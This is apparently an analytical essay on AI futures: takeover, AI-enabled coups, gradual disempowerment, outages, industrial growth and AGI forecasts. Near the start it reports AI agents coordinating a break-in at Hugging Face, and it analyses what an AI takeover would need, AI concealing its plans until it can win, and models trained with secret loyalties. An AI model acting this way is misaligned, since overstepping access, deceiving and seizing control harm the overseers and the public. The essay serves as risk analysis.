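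The incidents are very weak evidence that AI could hold power. Breaking into a company for a few days is very different from keeping control of it while its owners, the police and eventually an army try to take it back. Still, one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. That concern seems reasonable, because a more capable system might not leave as obvious a trail.

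### What a takeover would need besides computers

A September 2026 report by a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of some agents for several days in July. In a report for the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The July incident was probably a deviation. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so their scale doesn't clearly cover a world in which people survive but never regain control.

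To move from a deviation to a takeover, AI systems would need several things that a break-in does not provide.

| What the AI would need | Why | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that people can't switch off | Owners can stop programs or cut the power | How quickly people notice and respond |
| Secrecy or trust | People who found out early could still win | How well people monitor AI, and how readily they rely on it |
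| People to carry out its decisions | Laws, payments and access to buildings often depend on them | Politics and adoption by firms |
| Force | Governments have armies | Making weapons, or gaining control of existing ones |
| An economy that runs without people | Computers need electricity, repairs and new chips | Building robots and factories |

Events inside computers can move very quickly. In July, the agents attacked Hugging Face about three days after their first message on the main board. Gaining people's trust takes longer, but competition could speed it up. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to keep increasing AI's access to important systems until it has enough to cause a serious loss of control. After that, an ordinary malfunction could cause one, even in a system without unintended goals.

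Building an independent economy would probably take longest. Suppose that AI-run industry had to grow a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings, before it could do without people. That would take nearly seven years at one doubling a year, or about 20 months at one every three months. *AI 2027* assumes that a fully independent robot economy would double in about a year, and somewhat faster while it could still trade with people.

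In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, expects an AI to move against humans only around 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive alone. It would wait because killing everyone earlier would soon cut off its own electricity.

But AI could take control long before it could do without people. Dictators rely on other people's labor, and an AI could likewise govern through human workers without a robot economy. In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. That is two months after the committee's vote and two and a half years before the attack. Life during those years is mostly comfortable, with rapid growth and cures for most diseases, so few people see any reason to resist.

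### People who seize power with AI

People could also use AI to seize power. Such a coup would require systems that reliably follow orders, whereas a takeover by AI becomes possible when developers fail to control their systems.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe two main ways to gain that control. The first is to use a formal position, as when a president claims the right to command all military AI. The second is to build a secret loyalty into the AI itself. A few executives or security staff could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone, and then have it train its successors the same way. Once governments and armies depended on these models, the people they secretly served could take over by force, or gradually, by getting much better political advice than their rivals could.

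As in Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia, soldiers and officials could no longer protect the public by refusing orders. Even the supporters who helped a dictator into power would become replaceable.

A seizure of power by people could also come sooner than a takeover by AI. The plotters would already have money, legal authority and a human workforce, so they would not need to build a robot economy. They might not need superintelligence either, if their AI could do the work of the particular people who stood in their way.

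Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that it will seize control, but can increase the risk that people will use it to stage a coup. In the safer ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain solves alignment, and a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials then controls the world's most powerful technology. Its members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for any of them to plot against the rest but doesn't protect the public from the committee as a whole.

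Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI to obey the law, to refuse to help with coups, and never to secretly change the goals of later models. They don't know whether powerful people would allow such limits. The incidents of 2026 are little help in judging this danger, because a model with a secret loyalty could follow all its users' instructions until its real owners needed it.

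## Could people lose control gradually?

People could also lose control without any person or AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary competition could cause this even if AI improved only in small steps and no system ever plotted against its developers. They reason from how institutions work and do not test the argument with an experiment. The machine-learning conference ICML published a version as a position paper.

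### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy or leaving a bad job. The institutions also need people to function. Companies need staff and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and newspapers need writers. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underrate how much this need protects people, because no society has ever been without it.

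A company that replaces its staff with AI no longer has to offer wages or conditions that people will accept. People who earn less also have less influence as customers, so companies have more reason to produce what other companies and the owners of the AI want.

In culture, AI could write most of the news, songs and jokes, and keep people company. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that until now a way of life could last only if it kept people alive and productive, because a community that stopped growing food died out. If machines did all the work, customs and ideologies that harm people could spread without that limit.

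When people lose control in one area, they lose it faster in the others. An AI company with large profits can lobby for laws that favour automation, and AI-written media can make those laws popular. The laws then raise the company's profits further. People could ask the government to restrain the company, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only shifts the burden to the government. People would then depend on the government more while it needed them less.

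*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended risk that arises from many AI systems together, so testing one model before its release would not reveal the risk. Most precautions would have to come after release and address how society uses AI and whether people can still afford what they need.

### How tax revenue could stop depending on workers

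Suppose a country taxes all income at 30 percent. AI then takes over most of the work, so total income triples while wages fall by half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Wages | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax from wages | $18 billion | $9 billion |
| Tax from profits | $12 billion | $81 billion |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |

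The government is now three times as rich, but it has less reason to invest in its citizens. Before, a $10,000 training course that raised a worker's pay by $3,000 a year brought in an extra $900 a year in tax, so it paid for itself in about 11 years. If AI does the same job for less, the course brings in no extra tax. The government may still pay for it out of kindness or because voters demand it, but its budget no longer depends on whether the training raises workers' pay.

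When a government relies on taxes from workers, a general strike threatens most of its revenue. If a few AI companies come to pay most of the tax, the government will have more to fear from a threat to move their data centres abroad than from a strike. If AI also runs the police and the civil service, the government can carry out unpopular policies without much human help. Citizens can still vote it out, but they have to rely more on elections because taxes, strikes and the cooperation of officials give them less influence than before.

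Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on revenue from oil or other natural resources. Many of these states are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that a country could protect itself by acting before the money arrives. But the comparison may understate the danger, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and a government with advanced AI might not.

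### Christiano's two failures

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, had already described two ways of losing control, one slow and one abrupt.

Gradual loss of control comes from pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error works well for reducing the number of reported crimes but less well for preventing crime, since nobody can count the crimes that victims never report. AI makes trial and error much more powerful. A police force that relied on AI in this way might cut crime at first, then discover that discouraging complaints is an easier way to improve the figures.

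People would fix the early problems by choosing better measures. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to find the problems, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

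The abrupt failure requires AI systems that seek influence and, as in the takeover argument, behave well until they expect to win. They would stop cooperating once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano thinks this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more. It could also happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order that nothing obeys.

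The abrupt failure resembles a sudden takeover, except that people have first spent years making themselves dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe something closer to the slow failure. Their argument doesn't assume that any AI seeks power, so evidence that today's models behave well would do little to refute it.

### Would people let it happen?

People would still have votes, property and legal rights, and those who owned shares in AI companies could live on the profits. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a peaceful loss of relative power could even be good. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people think that was bad.

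Suppose people own half of all wealth, and AI-run companies that in practice answer to nobody own the rest. If people's wealth grows by 5 percent a year and the companies' by 15 percent, after 20 years people own only 14 percent of the total but are 2.7 times as rich as they were at the start. People could be comfortable despite this decline if the companies kept respecting their property. The comparison with the aristocracy is weak here because aristocrats could join the new economy, but people might not be able to if AI outperforms them at everything. Christiano also expects investors to end up surrounded by advisers who only make them think their money has influence.

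In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people would keep voluntarily handing over power even if well-aligned AI could warn them where their decisions were leading. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, one commenter calls the current technical plans necessary but not sufficient. Another replies that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, is directly relevant to the problem.

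Advice alone would probably not be enough. An honest AI might tell a manager that people will become powerless if every company replaces its staff. The manager could agree and still replace the staff, since refusing might bankrupt the company without stopping the others. Aligned AI would help more if it could get companies or countries to agree on limits and check that everyone kept to them.

However, competition does not always reward removing people. Some parents will pay extra for a human teacher, and a law requiring a person to approve large loans would apply to every bank. Even without a law, most companies can afford human approval if it adds 2 percent to costs, but few can keep it if it makes them ten times slower than their rivals. Countries that insist on it in those cases may fall behind those that don't.

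The premise that institutions serve people well is also open to doubt. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), an essay by a newcomer to the field, cites a study of 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002, which found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If that is right, ordinary people have less influence to lose but are also less able to defend it.

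In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and largely ignore resistance, conflict and differences between countries. English textile workers resisted by smashing power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters resisted by demanding protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also thinks that Europe's labour protections and the Chinese state's control over companies could lead to very different outcomes.

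He calls his alternative a "social singularity", in which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of very powerful AI that they change its course before it exists. The political backlash that investors feared after the November 2026 elections would be a mild example.

No one seems to have published a reply to Jedlička yet, but Kulveit and colleagues had already considered revolts and expected AI-assisted security forces to contain them. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it gives less reason to think people would win. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so resistance has the best chance early, when the danger is hardest to see.

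In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to undo the change. They would have no alternative to the AI systems doing the work, and those systems could stop them. People could also lose the skills they would need. If 5 percent of a profession's experienced members retire each year and nobody trains replacements, half will be gone after about 14 years. Lost skills would make a reversal slow and expensive, but people could learn them again. The loss of control would be permanent only if the AI systems or their owners could block any attempt to reverse it.

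### The outages of November 2026

A series of computer failures in the United States is a small test of how much people already depend on computers. The organisations involved gave different causes, according to the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

| Date | What failed | Cause given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft email and other services | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers |
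| 13 November | Air traffic control communications | A newly installed router and too much data |
| 16 November | Banking services at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's online services | An internal update |
| 17 November | An internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate failures caused by maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). He linked the NSA failure to repairs for a flaw that someone had discovered with AI in October in PHP, a programming language that many websites use (Khaleej Times, *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'*, 2026). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also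 blamed the bank outages on botched repairs (Forlini, *'A failure of implementation'*, 2026). The Washington Sun reported that the repairs had temporarily overwhelmed the systems, but Reuters could not verify this.

The explanation is plausible because AI can find flaws much faster than people can safely fix them. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in a bank's software, but the staff can test only 400 repairs. The backlog then grows by 600 a month. Bank of America added 1,000 contractors to the 3,000 employees already working on such repairs, but increasing staff by a third in our example would raise the number of repairs tested each month only to about 530. Waiting to install repairs is also risky. Google warns that attackers now use AI to study each new repair, identify the flaw it fixes and build an attack.

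Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that the failures had a common cause but could not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, thought so many failures in a short time were too improbable to be a coincidence and suspected a shared supplier, update or other dependency.

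Marlin's argument depends on how common such failures are. If they occur independently and average two a week, a year will more likely than not include a week with six or more. If they average one a week, the chance is about 3 percent.

Later findings on the largest failure did not support the official explanation about hurried repairs. On 1 December, Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, told Congress that a technician had failed to install a router in Arkansas in October. When the technician returned on 13 November, he did not know that the fibre-optic line had a fault, and he forced the installation through (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). Messages generated by the network then flooded it and disrupted 17 of the country's 22 en route control centres, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems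 failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. The work was part of a long-planned replacement of copper lines. AI does not appear to have caused the failure.

These findings are preliminary, and outsiders know much less about the NSA and the banks. The federal board that used to investigate serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, so the organisations have mostly investigated themselves (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Nobody has shown that an attack caused the outages or that AI was taking over.

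The outages show how much people already depend on systems they cannot easily replace. All US flights stopped for four and a half hours because of work at one minor site. But much of this dependence is older than modern AI. People also restored the service the same day, and they still have control if they can repair what breaks.

The backlog of repairs is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. A bank that cannot keep up has a sensible reason to let AI test and install repairs too. If that works, the bank needs fewer people who understand its software, and taking the job back becomes harder each year. But the pressure may ease. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of repairs to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

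### How could anyone tell?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. Some possible measures are fairly simple.

| What to measure | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of income and tax revenue that comes from wages | It falls year after year |
| How often policy follows majority opinion when large companies disagree | Majorities win less often than before |
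| Share of news and entertainment that AI produces | People rarely see anything that a person made |
| Planted errors that human reviewers catch in AI decisions | Reviewers miss most of them |
| Time an organisation needs to restore its services without AI | It grows from hours to months |

Counting how often people overrule AI would not be enough to show whether they are keeping control. A fall from 10 percent of decisions to 1 percent could mean that the AI had improved or that people had stopped checking. Planting errors to see whether people catch them would help distinguish the two. Christiano's slow failure is a danger here too, because an organisation could improve its figures without keeping any real control. A surprise drill in which staff work for a week without AI would be harder to fake.

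How long a gradual loss of control would take is uncertain, partly because nobody knows how fast AI will replace workers. Labour's share of income would fall by 30 percentage points in about 7 years at the pace of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and in 175 years at the pace of their modest one.

No particular labour share marks the point at which people lose control. People in a country with strong unions and courts might keep control even if few of them work, while people in a country with weaker ones might lose it much earlier. Government and culture could also change faster or slower than the economy. Jedlička thinks social reactions could take years or decades, and that a long period of quiet decline could end in a sudden revolt.

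## Which futures could unfold in months, which need decades, and can they combine?

The table compares how soon each of the five outcomes could begin and how long it could last. A gradual loss of control might take seven years or more than a century, while a share price can collapse in a morning. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the shortest estimate for a good transformation, arguing that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years by speeding up research.

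| Outcome | Earliest plausible onset | Shortest duration argued | Longest duration argued | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest impact | Already under way (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 3.5 years (modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues) | Several decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Reorganising firms and changing laws (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
| Market crash | Late 2026, if a small bubble has already burst (Mackintosh) | 18 months (Bank of England) | More than two years (Bernstein, from the dot-com crash) | How fast borrowing costs rise and share prices fall (Bank of England) |
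| Rapid transformation that goes well | 2029 (extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues) | A few years (Forethought) | A decade or so after full automation (Binder) | Building machinery and power supply (Binder) |
| Sudden takeover | 2027 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Seconds, for the attack itself (Yudkowsky) | Five years, for the build-up (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | How much AI speeds up AI research (Kokotajlo and colleagues) |
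| Gradual loss of control | Once AI is slightly better than today's (Kulveit and colleagues) | 7 years (at the pace of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario) | 175 years (at the pace of their modest scenario) | Competition to replace people (Kulveit and colleagues) |

These durations measure different things. Yudkowsky's seconds come after years of AI development, and the 7 and 175 years are how long labour's share of income would take to halve. The dates 2027 and 2029 come from scenarios, not forecasts.

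### Why some changes take days and others take years

Share prices move fastest because they depend on what people expect, and expectations can change over a weekend. Software can spread nearly as fast because a company can copy a finished model to thousands of machines. OpenAI's agents organised the July break-in at Hugging Face within days. Buildings and power lines take much longer to construct.

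| Project | Time taken |
|---|---|
| xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, inside an existing factory building | 122 days (2024) |
| Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, from groundbreaking to trial production | 8 months (2019) |
| First part of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas | About 15 months (2024–25) |
| TSMC's chip factory in Kumamoto, Japan | About 2 years 8 months (2022–24) |
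| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona | About 3.5 years (2021–24) |
| Typical US power plant, from requesting a grid connection to operating | About 5 years (plants completed in 2023) |

The chip factory times run from the start of construction to volume production. The last figure, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, covers power plants, so a data centre that only draws electricity may wait less. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power, as xAI did in Memphis with gas turbines.

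Slow construction can also hurt investors. Utkarsh Ahuja, founder of Moon Pursuit Capital, told Investing News Network that longer approval times can reduce returns even when demand is as strong as expected. If a company buys $10 billion of chips that last five years and then waits a year for electricity, the chips lose about $2 billion in value before they earn anything.

Laws and organisations change more slowly still. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and a large firm may need longer to reorganise around a new technology. Some of these steps can overlap, but an outcome cannot arrive until the slowest step it needs is finished. A cyberattack needs only software and access to computers, while a transformation that gives people better homes and hospitals also needs builders, materials and power.

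### The industrial explosion

In an industrial explosion, AI directs robots that build more robots, factories and power stations, which then help build still more. This could also speed up AI progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that build and run chip factories, whose chips train better AI, which designs better robots. But it considers an extremely sudden change unlikely, partly because these loops have time lags.

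Binder estimates the speed of an industrial explosion from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. For example, if 100 automated factories can make everything needed for 110 new ones in a year, while 10 old ones wear out, there will be 200 factories at the end of the year. Binder does this calculation for 402 industries at once, using the production methods of 2017 and assuming that machines do all the work.

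Binder finds that output could double roughly every year. At the US averages that Korinek and colleagues use, an economy that reinvested everything would take about three years to double. Binder's doubling time is shorter because the economy he models consists mostly of machinery, materials, energy and factories, whereas much of today's capital is in houses, shops and offices, which can't build anything.

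The doubling time depends on the assumptions. The second row below comes from Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) and the last from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Methods of 2017, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, with factories used as they are today | Just over 2 years |
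| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Better choice of production methods | 4 to 8 months |

These figures describe an economy already organised for growth, so the first doubling would take longer. An automated sector that doubled every year would catch up with the existing economy in four years if it began at one-sixteenth of that economy's size, or in ten years if it began at a thousandth. In Binder's fuller model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories might even hire more people for a while.

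Robots would be scarce too. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand became nearly unlimited at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best and usually two years or more in the West, though American car plants could convert in 6 to 10 months. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Manufacturers currently make enough of them for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

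Ten million robots working day and night would supply as many hours as about 44 million people. If two billion people do physical work, that is roughly 2 percent of them. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, so later waves of production could be faster.

Chips may be a harder limit. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argue that the most advanced chip factories are too complex to multiply every year. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more factories at once can make up for long construction times. The second point is correct in principle, but it would require a lot of simultaneous construction. If chip capacity doubled every year and each factory took three years to build, the industry would always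 need seven times its existing capacity under construction, compared with about 40 percent if each factory took six months. Binder concedes that he has not studied this bottleneck in detail and that it could be hidden within a larger sector in his data.

He is less worried about work that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That holds only if nearly all the displaced workers can do the remaining task. If the task needed rare skills, production would stop growing much sooner.

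Another commenter asks who would buy so much output. Ordinary consumers might not, but governments could use it for an arms race. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. Governments would therefore have a strong reason to allow an industrial explosion even if most voters disliked it. They would also need fewer taxpayers and soldiers, so the same factories that made people richer could speed up a gradual loss of control.

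The calculation is good evidence that physics and raw materials allow very fast growth after full automation. It is little evidence about whether full automation will happen, because Binder assumes it from the start. Even a modest delay in each round of building slows growth a lot. At one doubling a year, output grows tenfold in just over three years. If power connections, permits and chip factories stretched each doubling to five years, the same growth would take almost 17. AI software could improve enormously within months while most of the physical economy stays unchanged for a decade.

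### The market fall of September 2026

A brief sell-off in September 2026 showed how quickly worries about control can affect investors. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. On Monday, the main US index of chip shares fell as much as 6 percent, and Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, fell 8 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). Meta and Amazon, which buy the chips, were down only a little over 1.4 percent. Nvidia closed 3.3 percent lower, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

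Investors who expected fewer new data centres would sell in roughly this pattern, since chip suppliers would lose sales while their customers would save money. But investors had other reasons to sell that day. Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) reports that oil had risen above $108 a barrel and the Federal Reserve was about to decide on interest rates. Chip shares also tend to fall further than others when the market falls.

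The prices moved before any slowdown had happened, and chip shares recovered within about a week. A real slowdown could do more damage. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, told The Straits Times that leases, debts and power contracts would remain even if demand for computing grew more slowly. OpenAI's commitments average more than $180 billion a year, so about $90 billion could fall due during a six-month pause.

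Companies with large commitments therefore have a financial reason to keep going even when they think a pause would be safer. Max Kettner of HSBC called the market's fears "overblown" and thought a slower build-out could eventually make AI companies more profitable. He may be right about companies with plenty of cash, but profits several years away would be little help to a neocloud with loan payments due next month.

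### A crash followed by a transformation

AI shares could crash while use of AI is growing faster than ever, because the falling prices that benefit customers can also reduce suppliers' revenue. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, with many suppliers offering much the same thing. They cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023, or 13-fold on average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. If the price of a service falls tenfold in a year and customers use eight times as much of it, suppliers' revenue drops by 20 percent.

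A transformation would follow only if AI kept getting cheaper or better after investment collapsed, and if firms then learned to use it well. The first condition seems likely, because hardware and algorithms have both improved steadily for at least a decade. But some price cuts come from competition and could end once weaker companies go bankrupt. The second is much less certain, because many firms have been slow to turn AI into higher profits even during a boom.

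A short crash could delay the physical part of the transformation more than the software. If chipmakers cancelled new factories in 2027, ordered them again in 2029 and took three years to build them, the extra chips would arrive in 2032. The crash could thus cause a glut of chips, then a shortage just as firms were ready to use more AI.

### Ordinary growth until a sudden takeover

In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky said that he mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died within seconds. Christiano expected the change to be much more visible beforehand. He predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it ever doubled in a single year. He reasoned that slightly weaker AI would come before extremely powerful AI and would already be very useful.

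Yudkowsky replied that a slightly weaker system can have a far smaller effect. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they don't have even a tenth of our technology. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its plans would have good reason to wait, while one that could hide all of them might act. Regulation and slow adoption could also keep useful AI out of the economy until it was too late. Christiano thinks the chimpanzee comparison is misleading, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every model useful.

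*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* makes a narrower argument that is easier to accept: the skills that speed up an economy could come before or after those needed for a political or military takeover, so growth figures might give no warning. The July break-in supports this in a small way, because AI agents could already attack a company together while AI's effect on national productivity was still hard to see.

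For growth to look normal until the end, a dangerous system would have to appear before firms had made much use of systems nearly as good. People would also have to miss what it was doing or fail to stop it. And it would have to gain power without first building an industry of its own, because a doubling of electricity generation would be impossible to hide. It could do this by ruling through human workers and officials, or by inventing something that worked far faster than robot factories. The first route seems more plausible because it needs no unknown technology, but persuading or deceiving that many people would probably take much longer than Yudkowsky's few seconds.

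### A crash that delays dangerous AI but cuts safety work

A delay would make AI safer only if people used the time. Suppose dangerous systems would otherwise arrive in four years, and a crash with a two-year slump delays them by 18 months. Companies then have five and a half years to prepare. If they halve their safety staff during the slump and restore it afterwards, they get four and a half years' worth of safety work at the old staffing level, compared with four years' worth without the crash. If they never restore it, they get only two and three-quarter years' worth. Any lasting cut of more than about 27 percent would leave them with less safety work than if the crash had never happened.

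The crash therefore makes matters worse only if safety budgets fall sharply and stay low while research on more capable models recovers. Struggling companies might well make these choices, since new models bring in customers and much safety research does not. Independent safety groups could also lose funding if their donors had invested heavily in AI. But customers and insurers might demand better safeguards after incidents like those of 2026, and the richest cloud companies could afford to keep their safety teams.

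An extra year of delay would probably be more useful shortly before dangerous systems arrived than several years earlier, because researchers can do some safety work only on very capable models. A delay caused by a crash might not come at the most useful time, since investors would not time the crash to help safety research.

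## How likely are these futures, and how good are the forecasts?

The benefit of an extra year or two of delay depends on how close dangerous systems are, and forecasters' dates for AGI differ by decades. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but much of it exists because they answered different questions.

### When will AGI arrive?

The research organisation AI Impacts regularly surveys people who have published in leading AI journals or conferences. It published its newest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting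 tournaments. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project give their own dates.

| Source | Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
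| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 264 experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | A commercial system beats a top-tenth professional on 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, does well on exam and coding questions, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
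| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes a few easier tests, including an old video game | August 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Three authors, August 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |

Some of these dates are conditional. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if it does. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent (80% × 50%), and it doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that developers go as fast as they technically can. Someone could accept those dates and still expect AGI to arrive later because of a market crash or new regulation.

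Definitions explain only part of the gap. AI Impacts' definition includes physical work, so it should be harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet AI Impacts' forecast is eight years earlier. One possible reason is that the institute asked when most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, and people may take years to agree.

### How wording moved the date by 56 years

The clearest example of wording changing an answer is in the AI Impacts survey. The researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Under AI Impacts' published definitions, both require machines to be better and cheaper than human workers.

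The later date makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task by 2042, they could also do every occupation by then. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The word "occupation" may make people imagine replacing teachers and judges, and the resistance that would cause, even though the question is only about whether suitable machines could be built.

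Smaller changes in how a question is framed also affect forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues note that they can move the date by 10 to 15 years. For example, AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which AGI will have a 50 percent chance of existing, and others for the chance that it will exist by a certain year.

AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical, so changes in the answers over time are more informative than any single date. The median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Researchers clearly came to expect AGI sooner, although 2042 itself deserves little weight.

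Even a well-designed question can produce a misleading number if the answers are misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first panel report because it had presented predictions of other panelists' answers as probabilities. Suppose you think there is a 25 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. Because you expect progress not to be rapid, you might still predict that only 5 percent of the panel will say it was. Reporting that 5 percent as your probability of rapid progress would understate it fivefold.

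### The revised forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates several times in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder (last row of the table) was late 2029 at the start of the year. It moved to mid-2028 by April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and to November 2027 by August.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial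 deliberate slowdown.

The METR report surprised them because even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. That could mean AI is close to automating research. It could also mean the model is poor, which would be a reason to be more uncertain in both directions.

A simple calculation from their August update shows how sensitive these dates are. It starts with how much faster AI makes software engineers, counting a doubling of their speed as a gain of 1. The model assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a fixed rate until engineers are 20 times as fast, at which point AI can replace them.

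| Speed with AI in August 2026 | Time for the gain to double | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
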